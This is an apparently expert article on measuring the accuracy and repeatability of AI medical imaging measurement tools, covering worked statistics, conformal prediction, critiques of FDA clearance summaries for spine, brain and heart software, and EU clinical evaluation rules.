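A patient's aorta measured 50 mm last year and 52 mm this year. To judge whether it has grown, the clinician needs to know how much the tool's readings vary when nothing has changed. The ten patients had their second scans a few minutes after the first, too soon for the aorta to grow, so the differences between the two readings show this variation. From first scan to second, the readings changed by +1, −1, 0, +1, 0, −2, +1, 0, −1 and +1 mm.

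The within-subject standard deviation is the typical scatter of one reading around the patient's own average. With two scans per patient, it is the square root of the summed squared changes divided by twice the number of patients. The changes above have squares that add up to 10:

√(10/(2 × 10)) ≈ 0.71 mm

The factor of two is there because each change contains the errors of two readings. The *repeatability coefficient* puts that factor back and covers 95% of changes:

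1.96 × √2 × 0.71 = 2.77 × 0.71 ≈ 2.0 mm

In 95% of patients whose aortas have not changed, two readings should differ by less than this. Measured growth of 3 mm is therefore probably real. Measured growth of 1 mm could easily be error, but it doesn't show that the aorta is stable. If an aorta really grew by 2 mm, the tool would report more than 2 mm only about half the time. This error matters near a threshold, as with Patient 9, whose reading dropped from 55 to 54 mm within minutes.

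The tool measures change better than its limits of agreement would suggest. If the errors on two scans were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.63 mm, the errors in the measured change would have a standard deviation of 2.3 mm. The observed standard deviation is 1.0 mm, because much of the error is specific to the patient and recurs on each scan. Patient 10's reading was 4 mm too high on the first scan and 5 mm too high on the second, so the measured change was only 1 mm too high. A tool can therefore be too inaccurate to decide who needs surgery and still be good at detecting growth. The reverse is also possible, so the manufacturer needs to test both.

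Clinicians who worry only about growth can use a one-sided cut-off. Only 5% of unchanged patients would show an increase of more than 1.645 × √2 × 0.71, or about 1.65 mm. Obuchowski (2018) recommends such asymmetric bounds where they make clinical sense, in *Interpreting Change in Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers*.

Obuchowski warns that repeatability studies of imaging measurements tend to be small, and that the errors often vary with the size of what is being measured and often aren't normally distributed. In computer simulations, three common ways of estimating the coefficient worked well when the error was constant and normally distributed. Methods based on percentages or logarithms worked when the error was proportional to size. None of these methods was adequate under the other common patterns. The remedy is a *precision profile*, which reports the scatter separately at each size.

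The example has only ten pairs of scans, so the 95% confidence interval for the repeatability coefficient is wide, from about 1.4 to 3.4 mm. Even 3 mm of growth might therefore be within the tool's error.

All this holds only while the conditions stay the same. If a patient has the next scan on another machine, the relevant figure is reproducibility, which adds the variance between scanners to the variance within them. Suppose the scanners' average readings of the same aorta differ with a standard deviation of 1 mm:

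√(0.71² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.22 mm

Multiplying by 2.77 gives 3.4 mm, so a 3 mm change that was convincing on one scanner is not convincing across two. A hospital following patients with a heritable aortic disease therefore has a good reason to scan each patient on the same machine every time.

Changing the software also adds error. Peskin, Buckler and colleagues studied this with pairs of CT scans from 31 people with lung cancer. Eleven groups from industry and universities analysed the scans with twelve algorithms, which let the researchers separate each algorithm's repeatability from the variation between algorithms. Variation between algorithms affects hospitals when they switch supplier or install a new version, and the safest response is to remeasure the old scan with the new software.

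QIBA turned such figures into public claims. Chen-Mayer and Obuchowski (2016) describe its "Profiles" in *Statistical Issues in Testing Conformance with the Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance*. Each Profile states the performance a type of scan can achieve if every scanner, program and person involved meets set requirements. One of their examples is the percentage change in the volume of a solid tumour on CT. A manufacturer could adopt such a claim as its target, but would still have to show that its own tool conforms.

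### Gross failures and rejected scans

Suppose the ten patients came from a test in which the manufacturer sent 14 scans. The software rejected three and made a 14 mm error on the remaining patient, as it did with the patient in Tokyo. Adding that patient raises the bias from 1.0 to 2.2 mm and the mean absolute error from 1.4 to 2.5 mm, which fails the 2 mm limit. The limits of agreement widen to −6.1 and +10.4 mm, which is much too wide for the ten ordinary patients but still excludes the 14 mm error.

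The median absolute error is 1 mm with or without the failure. A median describes the error for a typical patient well, but a severe failure can leave it unchanged, so readers of a report that gives only medians should ask for the largest errors.

Bland and Altman met an outlier in their own data and kept it, although they suspected a technical fault, and remarked that in practice one could leave it out. That may be fair for a person blowing into a meter, where the operator can repeat the test. For software, the strange result may be exactly what the test exists to find. The manufacturer should report the failure separately and also give the statistics with it included:

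| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scans submitted | 14 |
| Rejected by the software | 3 (21%), with the reason for each |
| Measured | 11 |
| Gross failures (error over 5 mm) | 1 of 11 (9%; 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 41%) |
| Bias, all 11 measured patients | 2.2 mm |
| Limits of agreement, all 11 | −6.1 to +10.4 mm |
| Limits of agreement, without the gross failure | −2.2 to +4.2 mm |

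The protocol has to define a gross failure in advance. Counting the rejected scans as failures, as the FDA suggests, gives a worst-case failure rate of 4 in 14, or 29%.

The manufacturer should also publish the reference diameters of the rejected patients, so that surgeons can see whether most of them had large aortas.

### A range for one patient

Test-set statistics describe a group of measurements, but a clinician looking at a reading of 55 mm wants to know how wrong that reading might be. The FDA asks manufacturers to give the uncertainty in the units of the measurement, to cover the whole operating range, and preferably to display the uncertainty next to the value.

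The simplest range uses the bias and standard deviation from the test. For ten patients, the 95% range for a new difference is:

1.0 ± 2.26 × 1.63 × √(1 + 1/10), or −2.9 to +4.9 mm

A reading of 55 mm therefore corresponds to a reference value between about 50 and 58 mm. The screen could show "55 mm (50–58)" so that a surgeon can see the reading isn't precise enough to decide the case.

This calculation assumes a bell curve, but a family of methods called *conformal prediction* does not. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) explains the basic form. The developer sets aside a calibration group of *n* patients with reference values, lists the sizes of the software's errors in order, and, for a 90% range, picks the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. The ten errors in order are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm. Position 9.9 rounds up to 10, so the range is the reading plus or minus 4 mm. For a 95%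 range, position 10.45 rounds up to 11, but there are only ten errors. The method needs at least 19 patients to give a finite 95% range.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, even with a small calibration group, but only if new patients resemble the calibration patients. A new scanner can break it without any warning on the screen. The guarantee is also an average across patients, so if 10% of them have aneurysms, a 90% range could be wrong for every patient with an aneurysm and still meet it. The developer can calibrate separately for patients with large aortas, which again takes at least 19 such patients for a 95% range. The range is meant to contain the reference value, which will differ from the true value if the readers shared an error.

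Gross failures are a problem here too. Adding the 14 mm miss to the calibration group widens the 90% range to plus or minus 14 mm, which is valid but too wide to be useful. With hundreds of patients and a failure rate of 1%, the range would shrink back to the size of the ordinary errors and would not reflect the failures.

The basic method gives every patient a range of the same width, however clear or blurred the scan. Researchers have spent the past two years trying to make the range depend on the scan:

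- *COMPASS* (2025) adjusts the network's internal features so that the segmented area grows or shrinks, and calibrates how large an adjustment is needed. On images of stained tissue, its 95% ranges were about 20% narrower than those of the basic method (4,408 square pixels against 5,542).
- *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation* (2026) covers software that measures a structure by warping a labelled template onto the patient's scan. It widens the range in proportion to the volume and never includes negative volumes.
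- *ConRad* (2026) predicts the width from the scan, the segmentation and how uncertain the software is about the boundary. Earlier methods mostly handled areas and volumes, and this one extends to other measurements computed from a segmentation.

Narrowing the range by a fifth is worthwhile, but it won't make a tool with an 8 mm range precise enough to use. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) points out that methods that work on internal features need access to the model's internals, which a manufacturer has but a hospital that bought the product usually doesn't. The hospital can still apply the basic method to its own patients, since that method needs only readings and reference values.

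A related approach estimates the quality of each segmentation when no reference exists. *ConfIC-RCA* puts a conformal range around this estimate, and other researchers predict a range for the Dice score itself so that software can flag doubtful scans. These methods help catch a segmentation that has gone badly wrong, but they can't replace a range in millimetres, because a cross-section with a predicted Dice of 0.94 may still be 3 mm too narrow.

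## What authorised products have shown

Manufacturers rarely publish full test reports. For most US measurement tools, the best public account of testing is the *510(k) summary*, a short document that the manufacturer writes and the FDA posts online with its clearance letter. The FDA's reviewers see a much larger file, so a figure missing from the summary may still exist.

Clearance summaries follow roughly the same order. The letter comes first and gives the regulation and product code. The *indications for use* state which patients, images and users the clearance covers. A table then compares the device with its predicate, and the performance data come last. The indications and the performance data are the most useful parts for judging a measurement, because a reader can compare them to check whether the tested patients resemble the ones the software is for.

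### A lumbar spine tool

The FDA (2024) published one of the more complete summaries when it cleared the RemedyLogic AI MRI Lumbar Spine Reader (K241108) that October. The software outlines and measures the bones, discs and spinal canal on MRI scans of the lower back, and a radiologist or surgeon then reviews the results. The indications cover T2-weighted scans of adults and exclude scoliosis, fractures, tumours, infections, scans with contrast and complications after surgery, which rules out many spine clinic patients.

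Remedy Logic, the manufacturer, tested the software on one scan from each of 200 patients at three US sites. Five radiologists measured the scans without using the software, and the mean of their measurements was the reference. For the software to pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its mean absolute error had to fall below a limit set in advance, which was 2 mm for every length, including disc height and vertebral slippage (how far one vertebra has slid over the next).

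All 14 measurements passed. The average error for slippage was 0.6 mm, with an upper bound of 0.8 mm.

The predicate was CoLumbo, a similar tool from the Bulgarian company Smart Soft Healthcare. Innolitics' *CoLumbo* (2022), a transcript of the product's FDA file (K220497), shows the same limits for the measurements below. The table gives the average error and 95% confidence interval for each measurement.

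| | CoLumbo (2022) | RemedyLogic (2024) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 101 | 200 | |
| US sites | 7 | 3 | |
| Reference | Median of 3 radiologists | Mean of 5 radiologists | |
| Slippage | 0.9 mm (0.8–1.1) | 0.6 mm (0.5–0.8) | 2 mm |
| Disc height, middle | 0.8 mm (0.7–0.9) | 1.0 mm (0.95–1.04) | 2 mm |
| Vertebral height, front | 0.8 mm (0.7–0.9) | 1.6 mm (1.48–1.81) | 2 mm |
| Curve of the lower back | 2.6° (1.9–3.3) | 3.4° (2.9–3.9) | 6° |
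| Area of the dural sac | 14.8 mm² (12.4–17.3) | 17.2 mm² (16.5–17.9) | 20 mm² |

RemedyLogic did better than the predicate on slippage and worse on the other four measurements. Its error for vertebral height was twice the predicate's but still passed. The two companies tested different patients with different readers, so the table can't show which tool is better.

The weakest result was for the dural sac, the membrane around the spinal nerves. Its cross-section shrinks when the spinal canal narrows, and radiologists commonly use 100 and 75 mm² as cut-offs for moderate and severe narrowing. If the errors follow a bell curve with no bias, an average absolute error of 17.2 mm² means that about 12% of sacs with a true area of 100 mm² would measure 75 mm² or less.

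Remedy Logic also discloses that accuracy held up in every subgroup except for dural sac area on Philips scanners and in patients over about 50. It gives no figures for either exception. The age exception is important because narrowing of the canal mostly affects older people. Just over a third of the test patients were in that age group, and more than a fifth were between 18 and 21.

The Philips result may be due to one scanner model with a weak magnet, which produced 21 of the 38 Philips scans according to the list of scanners. Its field strength is 0.23 tesla, compared with 1.5 or 3 tesla for most hospital machines, and weaker magnets produce noisier images. A hospital with a modern Philips scanner therefore can't tell whether the warning applies to it, and should ask the company for the results by model.

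CoLumbo's summary reports no such exceptions. Smart Soft Healthcare states that accuracy held for all critical subgroups, including scanner manufacturer, but its test included only one Philips scan, and its table of results by manufacturer covers only Toshiba, Siemens and GE. Remedy Logic's summary looks worse on this point partly because its test could detect such exceptions.

Some printed figures also need checking. Remedy Logic reports an average error of 0.81 mm for the front-to-back diameter of the spinal canal, with a confidence interval from 1.78 to 0.83 mm. The lower bound can't be higher than the upper bound, and was probably meant to be 0.78.

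The reported interval for middle disc height, 0.95 to 1.04 mm, is about as wide as 1,000 independent measurements would give if the errors follow a bell curve and average 1 mm in size. The 200 patients, with five lumbar discs each, have that many discs. Under the same assumptions, 200 independent measurements would give about 0.9 to 1.1 mm. Either the errors within a patient were almost unrelated, or the analysts treated them as if they were. The software passes either way, since an interval 1.7 times as wide would still end at about 1.1 mm.

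### What a 2 mm limit allows

Neither company explains why it chose 2 mm. That limit on average error is moderate for a vertebra, which is usually 25 to 30 mm tall, but large for a healthy lumbar disc, which is only about 10 mm high in the middle. An average error of 2 mm corresponds to limits of agreement of about ±4.9 mm, so a tool that only just met the limit could report a 10 mm disc as anything from 5 to 15 mm. With RemedyLogic's average error of 1 mm, the range is about 7.5 to 12.5 mm, which is accurate enough to recognise a badly collapsed disc but too coarse to follow gradual wear.

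A useful check on any error limit is to compare it with the error of a program that ignores the scan. Middle disc heights among the patients could realistically have a standard deviation of 2 mm. A program that reported the average height for everyone would then have a mean absolute error of about 1.6 mm, and would pass in a test of 200 patients.

The same check is harder to pass for slippage, because most people have little or none. If 10% of patients have a 5 mm slip and the rest have none, a program that always reported zero would have an average error of 0.5 mm, slightly better than RemedyLogic's 0.6 mm. RemedyLogic's software may still detect slips, but its average error is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients had one, and the summary doesn't include that number. Separate results for patients with a slip of 3 mm or more would show whether the software detects them.

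Clinicians often diagnose spondylolisthesis, or a slipped vertebra, only when the slip is at least about 3 mm, although definitions vary. If errors follow a bell curve, a tool that only just met the 2 mm limit would report a forward slip of at least 3 mm in about 11% of spines with no slip. With an average error of 0.8 mm, the upper bound that Remedy Logic reported, that would fall to about 0.1%. Remedy Logic's result is therefore reassuring, at least for normal spines, but only just meeting the limit would not be.

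Surgeons also look at how far the vertebra moves when the patient bends, and commonly regard about 4 mm of movement as a sign of instability. They usually measure this on standing X-rays. RemedyLogic accepts only MRI, so its 0.6 mm figure is not evidence about judging instability this way.

### What the advertising adds

The comparison table shows one deliberate difference from the predicate, CoLumbo, which highlights measurements outside a chosen range. RemedyLogic does not highlight or report them. However, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears New AI-Powered Spine MRI Software*, the company claims that RemedyLogic flags incidental findings and identifies abnormalities. Neither function is in the cleared indications.

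The company may have been describing functions it sells elsewhere, or a wider product that includes the cleared software. A buyer should ask which functions the clearance covers, and should not assume that the 200-patient test is evidence for the rest.

### A brain tool tested on young adults

NeuroQuant, from Cortechs Labs, measures the volumes of brain structures on MRI and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. Its results usually go to neurologists. The FDA's August 2024 summary (K241098) covers a new version with three neural networks.

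Cortechs trained the main network, which outlines the brain's structures, on 1,473 scans from more than 16 institutions and tested it on 30 patients aged 20 to 40. The indications have no age limit. Doctors often order brain volumes because they suspect dementia, which is rare before 60. In older brains, the tissue shrinks, the fluid-filled ventricles widen and spots appear in the white matter. A test on young adults can't show how well the software handles these changes.

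Cortechs chose the Dice coefficient as its main measure. In the summary, it reports that the network met its criteria for accuracy and reproducibility, but gives neither the scores nor the criteria. It also gives no error in millilitres for any structure, although the product reports volumes.

The second network outlines white-matter lesions, which can come from multiple sclerosis or from disease of the small blood vessels. Cortechs tested it on 63 patients aged 25 to 87, and the average Dice coefficient was 0.70, against a required 0.50. A Dice score doesn't measure the error in lesion volume, and 0.50 is a lenient requirement even for overlap, because two outlines of equal volume meet it when only half of each lies inside the other.

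The third network detects microbleeds, tiny deposits left by leaking blood vessels. Its median F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.60, above the required 0.51. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the software misses four in ten microbleeds, and four in ten of its marks are wrong. Doctors count new microbleeds when deciding whether a patient can stay on the amyloid-clearing drugs for Alzheimer's disease, so errors this frequent need a careful human check.

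In Cortechs's defence, the summary leaves out most of the file, and it mentions separate "clinical validation testing" without describing the patients, who may have included older people. An earlier NeuroQuant with the same indications was already on the market and served as the predicate. US law requires the new version to be as safe and effective as the old one, and the FDA was satisfied that it was. But the comparison in 30 young adults tested this directly only for that age group. For everyone else, outsiders have to rely on evidence about the earlier version, which used a different method.

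A later product suggests that the field could do better than 0.50. Neurophet, a South Korean company, named NeuroQuant as a predicate for Neurophet AQUA AD Plus, and the summary on the FDA's website, dated January 2026, gives a required Dice score of 0.80 for white-matter lesions. The software averaged 0.90 on 136 scans. Dice scores rise with lesion size, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.90 may partly reflect different patients. The higher limit still shows that a manufacturer can name a predicate without copying its standard.

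### Repeatable and still far from the experts

Few summaries include repeat scans, which matter for following a patient over time. The summary for THINQ (K192051), transcribed in Innolitics' *THINQ* (2020), does include them. THINQ, made by CorticoMetrics of Massachusetts, measures brain volumes and used an older version of NeuroQuant as its predicate. Its review took 14 months, according to the FDA's database record (2020).

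CorticoMetrics compared THINQ's volumes with experts' volumes, and also with THINQ's own volumes from a second scan of the same person. These are the average differences for two small structures that are important in memory disorders.

| Structure | Difference from experts | Difference between repeat scans |
|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 14% | 1.6% |
| Right hippocampus | 12% | 1.5% |
| Left amygdala | 68% | 1.3% |
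| Right amygdala | 74% | 1.7% |

The software's measurements of the amygdala differed from the experts' by about 70%, while its repeat measurements agreed to within 2%. A difference that large and stable suggests that the software and the experts drew the border of the amygdala in different places.

An average difference of 1.6% between repeat scans implies that 95% of repeat measurements of the left hippocampus fall within about 4% of each other. The hippocampus typically loses 1 to 2% of its volume a year in healthy older people and 4 to 5% in people with Alzheimer's disease. One year's change would therefore be borderline evidence of shrinkage in a patient with Alzheimer's, and too small to distinguish from measurement error in a healthy person. Change over two or three years would be much more informative.

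If CorticoMetrics measured THINQ's reference population with the same software, the difference from experts affects both the patient's volumes and the reference volumes, and largely cancels when they are compared. It doesn't cancel if a hospital compares THINQ's volumes with another product's, or with a cut-off from a study that used manual outlines.

The whole-brain row of the accuracy table can't be right as it stands. The transcript gives an average Dice score of 0.94 and an average volume error of 30%. If one outline has 1.3 times the volume of the other, the Dice score can be at most 2/(1 + 1.3), or 0.87, even when the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger. CorticoMetrics may have used different definitions of "whole brain" for the two figures, for example with and without the cerebellum.

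Neurophet also reports results from repeat scans of 60 people. The average difference in volume between scans was 2.5% for deep structures and 1.8% for the cortex. The stated acceptance range was 1 to 5%, but presumably only the 5% limit applied, since a tool that measured no difference would otherwise fail.

### A heart tool that reports slopes

EchoMeasure, from iCardio.ai, measures the heart and the first part of the aorta on ultrasound. According to the summary published by the FDA (2024, K241430), the company tested it on 200 patients from two sites in different states, neither of which had supplied training data. The reference was the mean of three sonographers' measurements.

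The company did not use an average error as its main result. It fitted a line to the software's readings against the reference and required the lower end of the slope's confidence interval to stay above a minimum. The summary gives 16 slopes, and a perfect tool would score 1 on each. For volumes of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, they run from 0.91 to 1.06, which is good. Several diameters and wall thicknesses are much lower:

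| Measurement | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta at the sinotubular junction | 0.77 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Left ventricle, relaxed | 0.79 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Right ventricle, relaxed | 0.79 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Back wall of the left ventricle | 0.79 | 0.66–0.90 |

In eight of the 16 measurements, the whole interval for the slope lies below 1, so the software understates the differences between patients. It would tend to make large hearts look smaller than they are, small ones larger, or both, depending on the line's intercept, which the company doesn't report. If the sinotubular junction's slope of 0.77 also holds for changes within one patient, 5 mm of growth there would appear as about 3.9 mm.

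The summary also omits the pass mark. Every measurement passed, and the lowest lower bound was 0.664, for the back wall, so the pass mark for that measurement was at most 0.664. The company was therefore prepared to accept software that might understate real differences by about a third.

EchoMeasure's slopes were weakest for measurements that its predicate, Libby Echo:Prio, didn't make. The predicate reported ejection fraction and left ventricular volumes, and iCardio.ai added diameters and wall thicknesses, including four diameters in or near the aortic root. According to the comparison table, users could edit the predicate's results but can't edit EchoMeasure's, although the device description lists editing among the clinician's options. A hospital should find out which is true, because a radiologist who can't correct a line has to redo the measurement.

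iCardio.ai puts its median errors and other statistics in the labelling, which comes with the product. Hospitals should ask for it before they buy.

### Where a chain of predicates can lead

CoLumbo, RemedyLogic's predicate, measures the lumbar spine, but its own predicate was Siemens' AI-Rad Companion Brain MR, which measures brain structures. Smart Soft Healthcare also cited two Siemens chest CT tools as supporting references.

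A predicate shows that the FDA already accepts a kind of claim, in this case that software can outline a structure, measure it and pass the result to a doctor. The evidence that CoLumbo can measure a disc came from its own test on 101 spines. The weakness of the predicate route is that the size of that test, the patients in it and the amount published are left largely to negotiation between the company and the reviewers.

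Less evidence has been published for CoLumbo's later versions. The summary of version 3 (K241211), which the FDA cleared in August 2024, lists 12 more types of measurement and drops scoliosis and fractures from the excluded conditions, so clinics can now use the software on patients with these conditions within its indications. Smart Soft Healthcare tested this version on 100 patients, but the summary gives no figures for measurement error and doesn't state how many of the patients had scoliosis or a fracture.

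Version 3 then became the predicate for CoLumbo C-Spine, which measures the neck. The C-Spine summary, dated April 2026 and also on the FDA's website, again gives the errors, with an average of 0.90 mm for disc height in 95 patients, but omits the company's limits for them. Discs are thinner in the neck than in the lower back, so a 0.90 mm error is proportionally larger there, and readers can't tell whether the company tightened its limit to match.

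### Nine summaries side by side

Cortechs, the maker of the ninth product, was the most open about the limits of its testing. Innolitics' *NeuroQuant PET* (2026) transcribes the file for the tool, which the FDA cleared in August 2026. PET scans show where a radioactive tracer collects, and the tool reports each region's uptake as a ratio to that of a reference region. Cortechs tested it on 14 of the 62 people available. The tool's ratio differed from the experts' by more than 0.1 in three or four people (21 to 29%), depending on the region. Because the sample was so small, the confidence intervals run from 5% to 58%. Cortechs adds that neither its choice of cases nor its reference measurements were independent of the device, so the true performance may be worse.

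| Product | People tested | Error against experts, in the reported unit | Pass limit for that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINQ (2020) | 645 images, people not stated | Yes | No |
| CoLumbo (2022) | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| CoLumbo version 3 (2024) | 100 | No | No |
| NeuroQuant, main network (2024) | 30 | No | No |
| EchoMeasure (2024) | 200 | No, slopes only | No |
| RemedyLogic (2024) | 200 | Yes | Yes |
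| Neurophet AQUA AD Plus, brain structures (2026) | 60 | No, Dice only | No, Dice only |
| CoLumbo C-Spine (2026) | 95 | Yes | No |
| NeuroQuant PET (2026) | 14 | Only the share of people off by more than 0.1 | No |

Only two of the nine summaries give both the error and the limit. None gives limits of agreement, the largest error or the share of scans that the software rejected, so a 14 mm error like the one in Tokyo could go unnoticed in any of these averages. The newer summaries are no more complete than the older ones.

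RemedyLogic and CoLumbo are both cleared under 892.2050, whose special controls don't require performance figures in the labelling. The FDA (2024) database entry confirms that RemedyLogic has no authorised change control plan, so it doesn't need the stricter 892.2055. The two fullest summaries therefore contain more than the regulation requires, and buyers can reasonably expect the same of other manufacturers.

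### Surveys of the wider market

These nine are not a representative sample, but the surveys of 691 and 903 FDA-authorised AI devices found similar gaps in the public record. Both surveys covered many kinds of AI device, so they can't show whether measurement tools are better or worse documented than the rest.

Europe publishes less evidence because the EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and most measurement software is neither. Researchers who want to know what supports a CE-marked product have to search the journals.

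In a 2021 review, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. They sorted the papers by what each one tested, from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy up to effects on doctors' decisions, patients and costs. They found no papers on 64 of the products, and only 18 had evidence on anything beyond diagnostic accuracy.

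In a 2025 follow-up, Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 173 products on the European market in 2023. The share of products with at least one paper had risen from 36% to 66%, and the number of papers from 237 to 639. The proportion of studies done independently of the vendor had fallen from 49% to 45%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Having a published paper is a low standard, because one study of an early version on one hospital's scanners counts the same as ten studies of the current version. A paper on how well a tool detects disease may also not report the tool's measurement error. Even so, buyers are now more likely to find a paper than they were in 2020. Evidence about doctors' decisions, patients or costs has grown more slowly, and 31% of products in the follow-up had any such evidence.

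## Showing that a correct number helps patients

A program can measure the hippocampus to within a few per cent and still be no help to a neurologist. The tests in most 510(k) summaries compare the software's value with an expert's, but don't show whether doctors make better decisions when they have that value. Regulators address that question under *clinical evaluation*.

### Three questions about one measurement

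IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) breaks clinical evaluation into three questions:

- Is there a valid link between the software's output and the patient's condition?
- Does the software turn its input into accurate, reliable and precise output?
- Does using that output achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients, in the course of their care?

The European version of the scheme is MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), which isn't legally binding. MDCG accepts that the benefit of software may lie in accurate information, because the patient's outcome also depends on later tests and treatment. Manufacturers therefore don't have to show that patients live longer.

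For software that measures the hippocampus on MRI in people with suspected dementia, the link between the measurement and the condition is the easy part to show. MDCG accepts a link that the broad medical community recognises or that peer-reviewed papers describe, and many papers describe hippocampal shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease. But the hippocampus also shrinks in some other dementias and in long-standing epilepsy, so the literature is much better evidence that a small hippocampus is common in Alzheimer's disease than that a patient with a small hippocampus has the disease.

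MDCG wants separate evidence for each claim. One of its examples is an app that scores sleep from a phone's sensors and also estimates whether treatment with a breathing machine will succeed. The literature covers the effect of sleep on general health but not the treatment forecast, so the manufacturer has to study past patients. A company that said its hippocampal tool could predict who will develop dementia would also need separate evidence for that prediction. MDCG warns that prognostic software may need a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time.

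Whether the software measures correctly is a matter for the error statistics, such as the differences that CorticoMetrics reported for THINQ.

Whether the measurement is useful depends on who the patients are. Suppose the software flags any hippocampal volume below the 5th percentile for healthy people of the same age, so by definition it flags 5% of healthy people. If volumes in Alzheimer's disease follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred 1.5 standard deviations lower, the software flags 44% of patients with the disease.

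| Where doctors use the software | Share with Alzheimer's disease | Flagged people who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Memory clinic | 50% | 90% |
| Check-ups of older people without symptoms | 5% | 32% |

The measurements are equally accurate in both places. The calculation also favors the software because it assumes that everyone without Alzheimer's disease has a healthy hippocampus, which is untrue in a memory clinic. The manufacturer can find the real figures only by testing the software on the kind of patients it is intended for. IMDRF lets the manufacturer use existing data from studies of the same intended use, or of a different one if the manufacturer can justify the extrapolation.

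### When technical data can be enough

The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires clinical data, meaning information about safety or performance that comes from using the device. Article 61(10), in the chapter *Clinical Evaluation and Clinical Investigations* (2017), makes an exception if the manufacturer can justify why non-clinical tests alone are adequate. The justification must cover the risks, the device's interaction with the body, its intended clinical performance and the manufacturer's claims. Class III devices and implants don't qualify.

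*Article 61.10 Clinical Evaluation based on non-clinical data* (Kearney and Partridge, 2026) sets out what counts as clinical data according to BSI, a large certification company with a notified body. BSI classes tests on stored patient scans as non-clinical. In its view, software typically produces clinical data only when its intended users try it in their normal workflow, for example in a comparison with the same workflow without it. By that definition, RemedyLogic's test on scans from 200 patients produced no clinical data.

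MDCG seems to take a broader view, since it lists retrospective studies among its examples of clinical studies. Assessors may therefore disagree on whether a manufacturer with a good test on stored scans has clinical data or needs an exemption.

COCIR (2022), the European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, argues for wider use of technical data. A controlled test has a known right answer, which routine care often lacks. For some scans, researchers can establish the right answer only in retrospect, after a biopsy or an operation months later. Imaging software also affects patients indirectly, through what doctors do next. I find the argument convincing for simple measurements, because a trial of whether a more accurate measuring tool improves patients' outcomes would mostly test the radiologist and the treatment.

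COCIR describes software that measures organs and lesions on CT, compares them with a normative database and marks deviations. Before sale, the manufacturer would test the software on physical and digital phantoms, then on stored scans of patients with tumours, strokes and lung disease, comparing its results with manual outlines. It would run prospective studies only after sale, including a randomised trial of recurrence, disability and death after stroke. But the stated benefits at launch would include predicting clinical outcomes, so doctors would use the predictions for years before the trial could show whether they helped.

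Notified bodies have since become stricter. Team-NB's *Clinical Evaluation Based on Non-Clinical Data* (2026), the position of their European association, treats Article 61(10) as exceptional. It rules out the exemption for any device with a clinical claim that only clinical data can confirm, even if the claim is unstated. A maker of nerve stimulators can't qualify by claiming only that its device produces electric pulses, because such devices are generally used for pain. Difficulty in collecting clinical data doesn't justify the exemption, and a plan to run clinical studies after the device goes on sale suggests that clinical data were appropriate from the start. COCIR's volumetry example would probably not qualify, because of both its claims and its planned trials.

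Kearney and Partridge use two cases to show when the exemption applies. They accept it for dental software that displays images and measures distances, because dentists can read the images without the software and it offers no diagnosis. They reject it for a device that injects contrast dye during CT. Makers of similar injectors claim better detection of disease and have clinical data to support this, but this manufacturer left those claims out. Without them, it couldn't show that its injector was as good as the others.

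The disc tool is close to the dental case if it reports only heights and a radiologist checks them. The hippocampal tool isn't, because doctors order the measurement to help decide whether a patient has dementia, even if the brochure doesn't mention it. Aortic diameter is harder to place. It is a simple length, but a reading of 55 mm can lead to surgery, and Team-NB is less inclined to accept the exemption when a result triggers immediate treatment decisions. MDCG is more lenient in its example of software that outlines organs on CT and claims to detect aortic aneurysms. It considers a usability assessment sufficient in that case, alongside the established link and the technical tests, but adds that its examples don't guarantee acceptance.

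The Commission's December 2025 proposal would loosen the rules somewhat. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the current framework found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), the proposal would count more published studies as clinical data and let manufacturers use computer simulation as non-clinical evidence.

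Donawa (2026) is more critical in *Proposed MDR Amendments and Clinical Data Requirements*. The new wording drops the explicit demand for clinical data from the opening of Article 61, but the Regulation still defines clinical evidence as including them, so Article 61(10) remains the only way to avoid providing them. Donawa, whose company advises manufacturers, expects small firms to keep taking lower-risk devices to the United States instead. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal was still under debate in September 2026.

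### Why a percentile is a clinical claim

Few neurologists know whether 6.0 ml is a small hippocampus for a 75-year-old man, so brain software usually reports a percentile, the share of a reference population with a smaller volume. The claim then becomes that the hippocampus is unusually small, which can be wrong even if the volume measurement is exactly right.

The table uses invented figures and assumes volumes follow a bell curve. The patient is a 75-year-old man whose hippocampi together measure 6.0 ml.

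| Reference population | Mean | Standard deviation | Patient's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of 75 | 7.0 ml | 0.8 ml | 11th |
| Men of 65 | 7.5 ml | 0.8 ml | 3rd |
| Women of 75 | 6.5 ml | 0.8 ml | 27th |
| Men of 75, on scanners that give volumes 5% larger | 7.35 ml | 0.84 ml | 5th |
| Men of 75 in exceptionally good health | 7.2 ml | 0.7 ml | 4th |

The same correct volume can look ordinary or alarming depending on the comparison group. Age and sex are easy to match, but health is harder, because volunteers for brain research tend to be fitter and better educated than memory clinic patients, and researchers often exclude people with diabetes or high blood pressure. A patient with both conditions can get a low percentile partly because the comparison group is healthier.

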